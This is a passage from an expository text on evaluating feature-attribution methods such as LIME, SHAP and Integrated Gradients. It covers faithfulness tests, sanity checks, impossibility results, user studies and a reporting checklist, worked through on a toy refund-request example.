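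To compare five ways of removing tokens, Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and SST-2, then measured how much accuracy fell when they removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. Accuracy fell least when they blocked the model's attention to the removed tokens or replaced them with mask tokens. For RoBERTa on SST-2, deleting the tokens reduced accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention did. For BERT on the same dataset, setting embeddings to zero reduced it by up to 10.45 points more than using mask tokens did. This is evidence against the zero baseline that the Integrated Gradients paper suggests for text.

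Averaging over words proposed by a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option, even though the resulting texts probably looked the most natural. New words can suggest a different label, so a loss of accuracy doesn't always mean that the input was strange.

Their remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds a reduced copy of every training example, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of its tokens. It lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but raised accuracy on reduced inputs by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between ways of removing tokens. It is useful to people who train their own models, but an analyst who retrains a finished model is then explaining a different model.

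The objection is weaker for prompts with one sentence deleted, but it still applies to very short selections. "The parcel was brown" is a normal sentence, but nobody would send it as a complete refund request.

Hase and colleagues also compared explanation methods, usually allowing each about 1,000 passes through the model. Their random search measures random selections of the required size and keeps the best. The table gives results for ordinarily trained BERT models in percentage points, averaged over selections of several sizes. A negative sufficiency means the model was more confident with the selection than with the full text.

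| Dataset | Sufficiency: LIME | Integrated Gradients | Random search | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Integrated Gradients | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 20.0 | 43.8 | −1.5 | 82.2 | 34.0 | 87.4 |
| BoolQ | 2.2 | 20.8 | −0.6 | 52.0 | 16.8 | 55.8 |
| Evidence Inference | −16.1 | 1.2 | −17.1 | 47.6 | 26.5 | 42.8 |
| FEVER | −0.2 | 9.7 | −1.5 | 33.9 | 17.8 | 32.5 |
| MultiRC | −5.2 | 13.2 | −7.4 | 39.8 | 15.5 | 35.3 |

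LIME beats Integrated Gradients in every row on both measures, and it did so again on the models with Counterfactual Training. The test suits LIME because LIME computes its scores from inputs with blocked tokens, which the test also uses. Random search beats LIME on sufficiency in every row, but it optimises the same number that the test reports, so this doesn't show that LIME is worse than chance. Searching directly is a better way to find a short selection that preserves the output, and a local search that Hase and colleagues designed did better than random search.

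Counterfactual Training made many of these results worse. Random search lost up to 24.2 points of comprehensiveness, and its sufficiency on SNLI worsened from −1.5 to 15.4. Some of the good results on ordinary models therefore came from confident predictions on fragments unlike the training data.

### Random weights and planted causes

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing the model's trained weights with random numbers and computing the attribution again, a test that doesn't need reduced inputs. If the scores hardly change, they cannot depend much on what the model learned, however sensible they look. Zafar and colleagues' comparison with randomised upper layers was a version of this test.

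Passing this test is only weak evidence that the scores fit the model. Leave-one-out would pass on the refund request because C's score of 12 would vanish with random weights, yet it gives A the same score as D. The test also requires access to the weights.

A tester can also build a case where the right answer is already known. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with small models limited to ten words, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues did it by hiding an instruction in the context. Mariotti and colleagues built texts from sentences of different classes, for example two positive and two negative sentences from film reviews in random order. When a method explains the output "positive", it should give positive scores to the positive sentences and negative scores to the negative ones.

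The result for each text is

TextFocus = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN).

TP and FN are the total positive and negative scores in sentences of the target class. FP and TN are the positive and negative totals in the other sentences. Each sentence's contribution is divided by its length. As printed, the definitions make TN and FN negative, but the formula makes sense only with absolute values. For example, if the target-class sentences have totals of 6 and −1 after this division, and the others have totals of 1 and −4, TextFocus is (6 + 4)/12 = 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5.

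| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | Emotion (tweets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| GradientSHAP | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |

All three classifiers were versions of DistilBERT. Integrated Gradients also passed the randomisation test. On 2,000 texts built from SST-2, it averaged 0.91 with the trained model and 0.51 with a random one.

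GradientSHAP's poor result is weak evidence about Shapley values. With the same baseline, it estimates nearly the same quantity as Integrated Gradients, so a gap of 0.3 to 0.4 between them suggests added noise or too few samples. The researchers increased the number of samples until the scores added up to within 1% of the correct total, but individual scores can still be wrong when their sum is right. They didn't test Kernel SHAP.

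The method assumes that a positive sentence contains no evidence for "negative", which is often untrue of film reviews. To reduce this problem, Mariotti and colleagues used only sentences that the model classified correctly in isolation. The combined texts are also unusual, since few reviews alternate between positive and negative sentences. And TextFocus tests only which sentence gets a high score, not how large each score should be. Even so, the result is a useful contrast to the removal tests, where Integrated Gradients did worse than LIME on every dataset.

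### Sentence scores on biographies

Rezaee and colleagues ran the most direct test of these methods on sentences in prompts. They turned the fact boxes of Wikipedia biographies into lists of short sentences, such as "The debutyear is 1993." A language model then had to write a biography from those facts alone. Each attribution method scored the prompt's sentences, about 15 on average, for their influence on a chosen sentence of the biography. The researchers selected the sentences with positive scores and had the model write again, once from the selection and once from the rest:

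S = retention of the target sentence with the selection alone,

C = retention of the target sentence without the selection,

gap = S − C.

They call S sufficiency and C comprehensiveness, but here higher sufficiency and lower comprehensiveness are better. This is the reverse of ERASER, because S and C measure what remains of the target sentence, while ERASER measures what is lost. The gap equals ERASER's comprehensiveness minus ERASER's sufficiency. For the refund request, the gap is 0 − 0 = 0 for {C} and 12 − 0 = 12 for {A, C}.

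The researchers measured retention in three ways. Entailment uses another model to assess whether the new text implies the target sentence. Cosine similarity compares the target with the closest sentence in the new text. The third measure is the log-probability of the target sentence, rescaled so that the full prompt scores 1 and an empty prompt scores 0. The table shows the gaps for Llama-3.1-8B.

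| Method | Entailment | Cosine similarity | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, text output only | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash rates the sentences | 0.120 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| ESCI (the researchers' own method) | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Gemma-2-9B rates the sentences | 0.083 | −0.015 | −0.056 |
| Llama-3.1-8B rates the sentences | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| String matching | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
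| Mistral-7B rates the sentences | 0.050 | −0.010 | −0.064 |
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

String matching selects every fact that shares names, numbers or similar words with the target sentence, without running the model. It ranks sixth by entailment, second by cosine similarity and first by log-probability, which rewards keeping the target's exact words, as string matching does. Llama's ratings of its own prompt beat string matching by entailment, but on the other two measures they do worse than every method except random choice. Their gaps on those two measures are negative, which means that removing the facts Llama rated as important preserved the target sentence better than keeping only those facts.

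LIME is first or second on every measure. It used up to 1,000 masks per prompt and fitted a lasso to the BERTScore between each new biography and the target sentence. Rezaee and colleagues avoided fitting LIME to cosine similarity because the test also uses that measure, which would have given LIME an advantage. But BERTScore also compares embeddings, so LIME may still have some of that advantage in the second column.

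Access to Llama's probabilities raises LIME's gap, as measured by entailment, only from 0.131 to 0.149. Leave-one-out, which needs about 15 deletions per prompt, reaches 0.123, so on this task it provided most of LIME's benefit with a small fraction of the computation.

The gaps depend on how many sentences are selected, so the negative gaps for random choice are weaker evidence for the other methods than they seem. The random method usually picks few sentences, which leaves most of the facts in the remainder. In the refund request, a random single sentence has an average gap of 0 − 9 = −9, a random pair has 0, and a random three sentences have 9 − 0 = 9. Selecting the whole prompt gives 12, the largest gap possible. Each method here selected as many sentences as had positive scores, so its gap partly reflects that number.

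The methods also disagreed about which sentence mattered most. The researchers measured how often one method's top sentence was among the other's two highest-scoring sentences. Each pair of methods has two values, because either method can serve as the reference. With 15 sentences and no ties, the value expected by chance is about 0.13.

| Pair of methods | Agreement |
|---|---|
| LIME and leave-one-out | 0.63 and 0.76 |
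| GradientSHAP and leave-one-out | 0.41 and 0.49 |
| GradientSHAP and LIME | 0.37 and 0.40 |
| Input times gradient and LIME | 0.20 and 0.21 |
| Attention rollout and LIME | 0.12 and 0.17 |

LIME and leave-one-out agree most closely, which is expected because both remove sentences and record the same log-probability. Attention rollout, which follows attention weights through the layers, agrees with LIME about as often as a random choice would.

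Rezaee and colleagues repeated the test with Gemma-2-9B. In the log-probability results, each of Gemma's sixteen sufficiency and comprehensiveness values equals, to three decimal places, the corresponding Llama value plus a round number such as 0.050 or 0.150. Separate tests of two models would almost never produce this pattern. Until someone explains it, the Gemma figures don't count as independent confirmation, and the Llama figures should be replicated too.

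### Keeping the same amount of text

Zhao and Shan's "soft" versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness keep each token with a probability equal to its score, which avoids having to choose a fixed number of features. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that this favours methods whose scores are high on average. On IMDb reviews with a Llama model, Integrated Gradients kept 18 words on average and random scores kept 80. The random scores got a higher, and therefore better, soft sufficiency of 0.132, against 0.089 for Integrated Gradients.

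Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average probability of keeping a token equals a target π:

(1/m) · Σ sᵢ^α = π.

Dividing the refund request's Shapley values by 8 gives 0.25, 0.25, 1 and 0, which keep 37.5% of the sentences on average. With α = ½ they become 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 0, which keep 50%. The expected output rises from 5.25 to 9, although the ranking of the sentences is the same. The correction removes this effect from comparisons between methods.

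After the correction, Integrated Gradients did better than random scores on sufficiency with both models tested, by 0.504 to 0.427 and by 0.458 to 0.365, averaged over five datasets. On comprehensiveness, it did better by 0.864 to 0.779 with one model and tied at 0.499 with the other. Huang and Chan did not test LIME or SHAP. The correction would be awkward for LIME with a lasso, because a score of 0 stays at 0 under any positive power. If 90% of the sentences score 0, no positive power can make the method keep half of them.

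### Comparing with random selections

A sufficiency of 0.62 means little unless one knows what an arbitrary selection of the same size would get. ICE, the framework of Basu and Chakraborty, supplies that comparison. It first calculates how much of the output a selection r preserves:

share preserved = (v(r) − v(empty)) / (v(full) − v(empty)).

It then does the same for 50 or 100 random selections of equal size. The win rate is the share of these random selections that the explanation beats. Unnatural text affects both the explanation's result and the random ones, so much of its effect cancels out.

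For the refund request, {A, C} preserves everything. It preserves more than four of the six possible pairs and ties with the other two, itself and {B, C}. Ties count as losses, so the best possible pair has a win rate of only 67%. Each sentence alone has a win rate of 0, because all four preserve nothing and therefore tie. On short prompts, a tester should therefore list all selections of the same size and report ties separately.

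Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient explanations on seven language models and four English datasets. Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations had win rates below 50%. They call these combinations anti-faithful, but that label is too strong for most of them, since 16 of the 18 had win rates between 40% and 50%. Some individual explanations clearly failed. For a review containing "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the gradient method picked the word "a" and did worse than every random selection.

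They also tried replacing the words with passages from other examples instead of deleting them. For Llama 3.2's attention scores on e-SNLI, the win rate fell from 86.4% to 42.6%, while for Qwen 2.5 it barely changed, from 77.3% to 77.5%. It's hard to say which Llama figure is more reliable, because passages from elsewhere can change whether one sentence implies another, so replacement adds evidence as well as removing it. A result is more convincing if it holds under both deletion and replacement than if it holds under only one.

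LIME and Integrated Gradients appear only in the tests on BERT. On SST-2, LIME's selections preserved 0.617 of the output and Integrated Gradients' selections preserved 0.492, but only 11.4% of LIME's selections and none of Integrated Gradients' beat the random selections by a statistically significant margin. On IMDb, neither method had a significant result, while plain gradients had one on 57.4% of the reviews. Even where a method had no significant results, some of its selections may have been better than random. With 100 random selections, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. If the correction for multiple tests covered all 500 texts together, at least 50 of them had to reach that value before any could count as significant.

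### A minimum set of tests

The first four tests below check one explanation, and the last two check whether the method works on the model at all.

1. Run the model with only the selected sentences and then without them, as for any label, and say whether higher or lower is better.
2. Do the same for random selections with the same number of sentences, using every such selection if there are few.
3. Compare the explanation with a rule that ignores the model, such as string matching. If the rule does as well, the test gives no reason to prefer the explanation.
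4. Repeat the first two tests with another kind of removal and another measure of the output, preferably one that the attribution method didn't use to compute its scores.
5. Add a sentence that changes the output, confirm the change by running the model, and check that the sentence gets a high score. Then add a paraphrase of it, to see whether the method still finds either one.
6. If the weights are available, randomise them and check that the scores change.

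For a prompt of twenty sentences, the first two tests take 202 runs with 100 random selections. Repeating them with a second kind of removal brings the total to 404, which is fewer than the 3,802 runs needed to estimate the Shapley values from 100 orders and their reverses.

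## What may be concluded from the scores

Faithfulness tests check whether scores match the model's behavior on the edited inputs the tester tries. Readers usually want to conclude more from the scores, such as what would happen if a feature changed or whether the model is fair. These conclusions can be wrong even when the scores are correct.

### Whether changing a feature will change the output

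A high positive score from SHAP or Integrated Gradients does not, in general, imply that raising the feature will raise the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this. Models with a single feature are enough to show why. Let the input be x = 1 and the baseline x = 0. Each model below follows one straight line up to x = 0.5 and another from there on.

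| Model | Output up to 0.5 | Output from 0.5 | Score at x = 1 | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | x | x | 1 | Output rises |
| Q | 3x | 2 − x | 1 | Output falls |
| R | 2x | 1 | 1 | None |
| S | 1 − x | x | 0 | Output rises |

With a single feature, completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0), so every complete method gives the scores in the table. P, Q and R have the same score but respond differently to a small increase in x. P and S are identical near the input but have different scores.

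The theorem extends this to models with many features and makes two assumptions:

- The feature can take any value in an interval around its current one, and the baseline gives some weight to values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.
- The possible models include ones that combine the behaviour in question near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size built from ReLUs can do this.

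The attribution method must be complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

Now suppose a user wants to tell two behaviours apart, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls", by applying some rule to the scores. The rule's specificity is its lowest chance of a correct answer over all models with the first behaviour, and its sensitivity is the same for the second. The theorem states that

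specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1. The rule "a positive score means the output rises" does no better, because it is always wrong about Q.

This is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the average case over simple models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They conclude that the score at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope for between 25% and 50% of the models. For example, with n = 2 and a baseline distribution with a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6, the slope is positive when a is above 0.5, but the score is positive only when a is above 2.5, so the signs differ for 30% of the models. The 25% to 50% range requires a condition on the baseline's mean that the printed proposition omits. With a single baseline at x = 0.77, for example, the signs differ for only about 2% of the models.

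They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used each feature's score to predict whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. Predictions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that adds random noise to the input sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on the images.

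The result for the first task is partly due to how the researchers read the scores. They predicted the direction from the score alone, but even in a linear model the score is the weight times the distance from the baseline, so a feature with a positive weight has a negative score when its value is below the baseline. If half the features are below the baseline, the sign of the score gives the right direction only half the time. This may also be why Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum, since no feature can be below it. Users do make this mistake, so the experiment is a fair test of a common way to read the scores, though it is weaker evidence about the scores themselves.

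### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't apply to LIME, which isn't complete, or to a model known to be linear. As stated, it also doesn't cover sentences that are either present or absent, because they have no nearby values. But a similar problem arises for such sentences. The refund rule and the linear model v = 2a + 2b + 8c have the same Shapley values, yet deleting A lowers the output only in the linear model.

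The theorem also does not show that the scores are wrong. Shapley values still divide the output as their axioms require, and a high score can still suggest which feature to test. Sarpong and Commey say the theorem proves that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, but that is different from what it proves.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs that answer it. Suppose a watermark on an X-ray should not affect a prediction. The analyst varies the watermark's pixels at random and checks whether the output moves. If the output's slope never exceeds L, and the question is whether the output changes by at least ε within a distance δ, they give the chance that n runs detect a change in one feature as

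1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a 92% chance. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and ten pixels need about 20,000 runs for a chance above 90%. Testing one sentence takes two runs, one with the sentence and one without it.

### Whether a score of zero means that the model ignores the feature

In model S, x has a score of 0 although the output depends on it. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials whose researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of how a treatment affects survival. A Shapley value near zero doesn't establish this, because a rule's effects in different combinations of rules can cancel out. A direct way to check whether a rule has an effect is to drop it and recalculate the hazard ratio.

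A sentence that influences the output can still score zero because other sentences repeat its information, a lasso penalty sets its weight to zero, or the method uses too few samples. Deleting the sentence alone, and then together with any sentences that repeat it, tests its influence better than computing a more precise score.

### Whether a clean explanation shows that the model is fair

An explanation that gives little weight to race or sex does not establish that a model is fair. Fairness concerns how the model treats many people, while a local score concerns only one prediction, and other features can carry the same information as race or sex. According to Sarpong and Commey, Slack and colleagues showed that a developer can also deliberately build a model that discriminates while its LIME and SHAP explanations hide the feature it relies on.

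An auditor should not accept a developer's attribution plots as proof. The auditor can test for unequal outcomes by comparing the model's decisions across groups of real applicants. To test whether the protected feature directly affects the decision for a given applicant, the auditor can change only that feature and rerun the model.

### Whether the scores show causes in the world

A model can use variables that have no relationship with what it predicts. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls these suppressor variables and lists LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients among the methods that give them nonzero scores.

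Suppose a shop's model predicts the weight of a parcel's contents by subtracting the weight of the box from the total weight. The average total is 2.5 kg and the average box is 0.5 kg. With these averages as the baseline, a parcel that weighs 4 kg in total, including a 1 kg box, gets a score of 1.5 for the total and −0.5 for the box. The box's negative score correctly describes the model, which subtracts the weight of the box. But it would be wrong to conclude that heavy boxes tend to have light contents, because the two weights are unrelated in this shop's parcels.

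Another reason for caution is that equally good models can give different scores. *Signal or noise?* compared networks trained on the same heart recordings with different random seeds. All the networks performed well, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. Each map may be right about its own network, but a researcher looking for signs of heart disease shouldn't rely on a single network's map.

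### How data scientists use SHAP

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a dataset, a model and an explanation tool. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature and can be plotted directly. The data came from the 1994 US census, and the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers had planted several problems, such as changing the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data.

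On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as finding one. Four noticed the problem with age, and one noticed that three job categories were the same category under different names. Yet participants rated their confidence that they understood the plots at an average of 5.6 out of 7. One saw that age 38 had the largest positive effect, couldn't explain it, and decided that it made sense.

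The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw the real plots, and the others saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. The rearranged plots made participants less confident in the model, but not significantly less willing to deploy it. Overall, about two thirds gave the model a favourable deployment rating.

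Only 5.6% of participants could accurately explain the score axis in a plot of a single prediction, and 54.6% did not understand it at all. These figures combine SHAP and GAM users, but the SHAP users read their plots less accurately. One participant inferred from a SHAP plot that the model was not much affected by ethnic or gender bias.

The survey had no group without a tool, so it couldn't show whether the tools did harm. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, added such a group in a preregistered experiment with 119 practitioners. Those who used static plots from SHAP or a GAM spent about a fifth as long on the task as the group without a tool, and their answers about the data and model were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools did not solve the problem, and they required more mental effort. The researchers' explanation is that people stop looking once they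 have an answer that seems good enough, which fits the shorter times. But the main comparison combines SHAP with GAMs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of SHAP.

### Looking for a fault nobody has named

Developers often hope that an explanation will reveal a problem they had not thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) by training image models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on a signal, they added the signal to images without it and counted how often the prediction switched to the associated class. They classed a model as relying on the signal if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal.

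The table shows how closely Integrated Gradients maps resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A value of 1 is a perfect match, and unrelated images score close to 0.

| Model | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the tag | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Does not rely on the tag | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

Integrated Gradients highlighted the tag when the model relied on it. But for dog breeds it highlighted the tag almost as much when the model didn't, so the map alone could not show which model relied on the tag. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

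In a separate study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for deployment. Only one of two groups was warned about possible spurious signals. In both groups, the median rating for the faulty model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, so SmoothGrad made people more hesitant but didn't lead them to reject the model. The only median below 3 was a 2, from people who had been warned and used a method that tests for concepts chosen in advance. Participants did not see LIME, SHAP or Integrated Gradients, so the study is only indirect evidence about those methods.

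### Explanatory inversion

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, ask whether explanations start from the output and rationalise it, which they call explanatory inversion. They measure it with

inversion score = √[ (R² + (1 − F)²) / 2 ].

R is the correlation between changes in a feature's score and changes in the output when the feature is altered. F is the average change in output from altering one feature at a time, weighted by the features' scores. A lower inversion score is better.

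The main test added a new feature that followed the model's output, such as a bright pixel that appeared only in images of one class. The feature was added after training, so the model could not have learned the association. Methods including LIME and SHAP still often gave it credit. The proposed remedy alters each feature slightly, recalculates the scores and checks whether they are stable. On the artificial data, it reduced inversion by only 1.8% on average.

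The evidence for inversion is weaker than the name suggests. A bright pixel can change a network's output even if it never appeared in training, and a method that reports this effect is correct. If the model ignored the pixel, its exact Shapley value, computed by replacing it, would be 0. Demonstrating inversion would require removing the pixel and showing that the output stays the same under every mask.

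The formula also has problems. A high R raises the inversion score, even though complete scores have to change when the output does. One sentence in the paper contradicts the formula by stating that a higher R means less inversion. F favours methods that measure single deletions. If we rescale the refund request's output to run from 0 to 1, the leave-one-out scores get a perfect F of 1 and the Shapley values get 0.67, even though leave-one-out, unlike the Shapley values, doesn't distinguish A from the irrelevant D.

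### Faults that attribution did find

The best-documented success comes from the LIME experiments on newsgroup posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", a fault that no one had planted and that ordinary testing had missed. The classifier's poor accuracy on web pages about religion confirmed the weakness, and accuracy improved after the researchers removed many such features and retrained it.

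Other successes involve planted faults. LIME helped students notice that a classifier was using snow in the background to identify wolves, and ContextCite usually ranked a hidden instruction first. In the 2020 study of SHAP and GAMs, some participants became suspicious of the spike at age 38. These cases show that attribution can point to a fault, but not how often it finds important faults in ordinary use.

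Attribution is most reliable here when the analyst already suspects a visible signal. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the scores on inputs that contain the signal, for the output it is supposed to favour. The analyst should then add the signal to other inputs and see whether the predictions change. For prompts, this means inserting the suspect sentence into other customers' letters.

### A reporting checklist for the refund request

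Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that any study using attribution scores should report. Items R1 to R3 specify the question, R4 to R7 the method, and R8 to R10 the evidence. They offer the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard. For the Shapley values of the refund request, it could be filled in as follows:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| R1. Model and output | The toy refund rule; rise in the log-probability of "pay the refund"; one letter |
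| R2. Features and display | Four whole sentences; signed scores, not rescaled or rounded |
| R3. Baseline | An empty prompt, with a score of 0 |
| R4. Value function | Deletion, with the remaining sentences in their original order |
| R5. Sampling design | All 16 masks, averaged over all orders |
| R6. Axioms | Efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity hold |
| R7. Approximation | None; no random seed needed |
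| R8. Sanity check | Not applicable, because the rule has no trained weights to randomise |
| R9. Faithfulness and stability | C alone gives 0 and A with C gives 12; removing D changes no other score, but removing B raises A from 2 to 6 |
| R10. Known failure modes | A and B are redundant, so their scores don't show that deleting both lowers the output to 0 |

With a real language model, R1 would also need the model's version and the exact reply, and R8 would need a test with randomised weights or a statement that the weights were unavailable. If the analyst had estimated the scores by sampling, R7 would need the number of runs, the seed and error bars.

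The checklist has no entry for the conclusion authors draw or the run that tests it. An eleventh entry could cover both: "Deleting C lowers the score from 12 to 0, and deleting A alone changes nothing. We tested one letter and make no claim about how the shop treats other customers."
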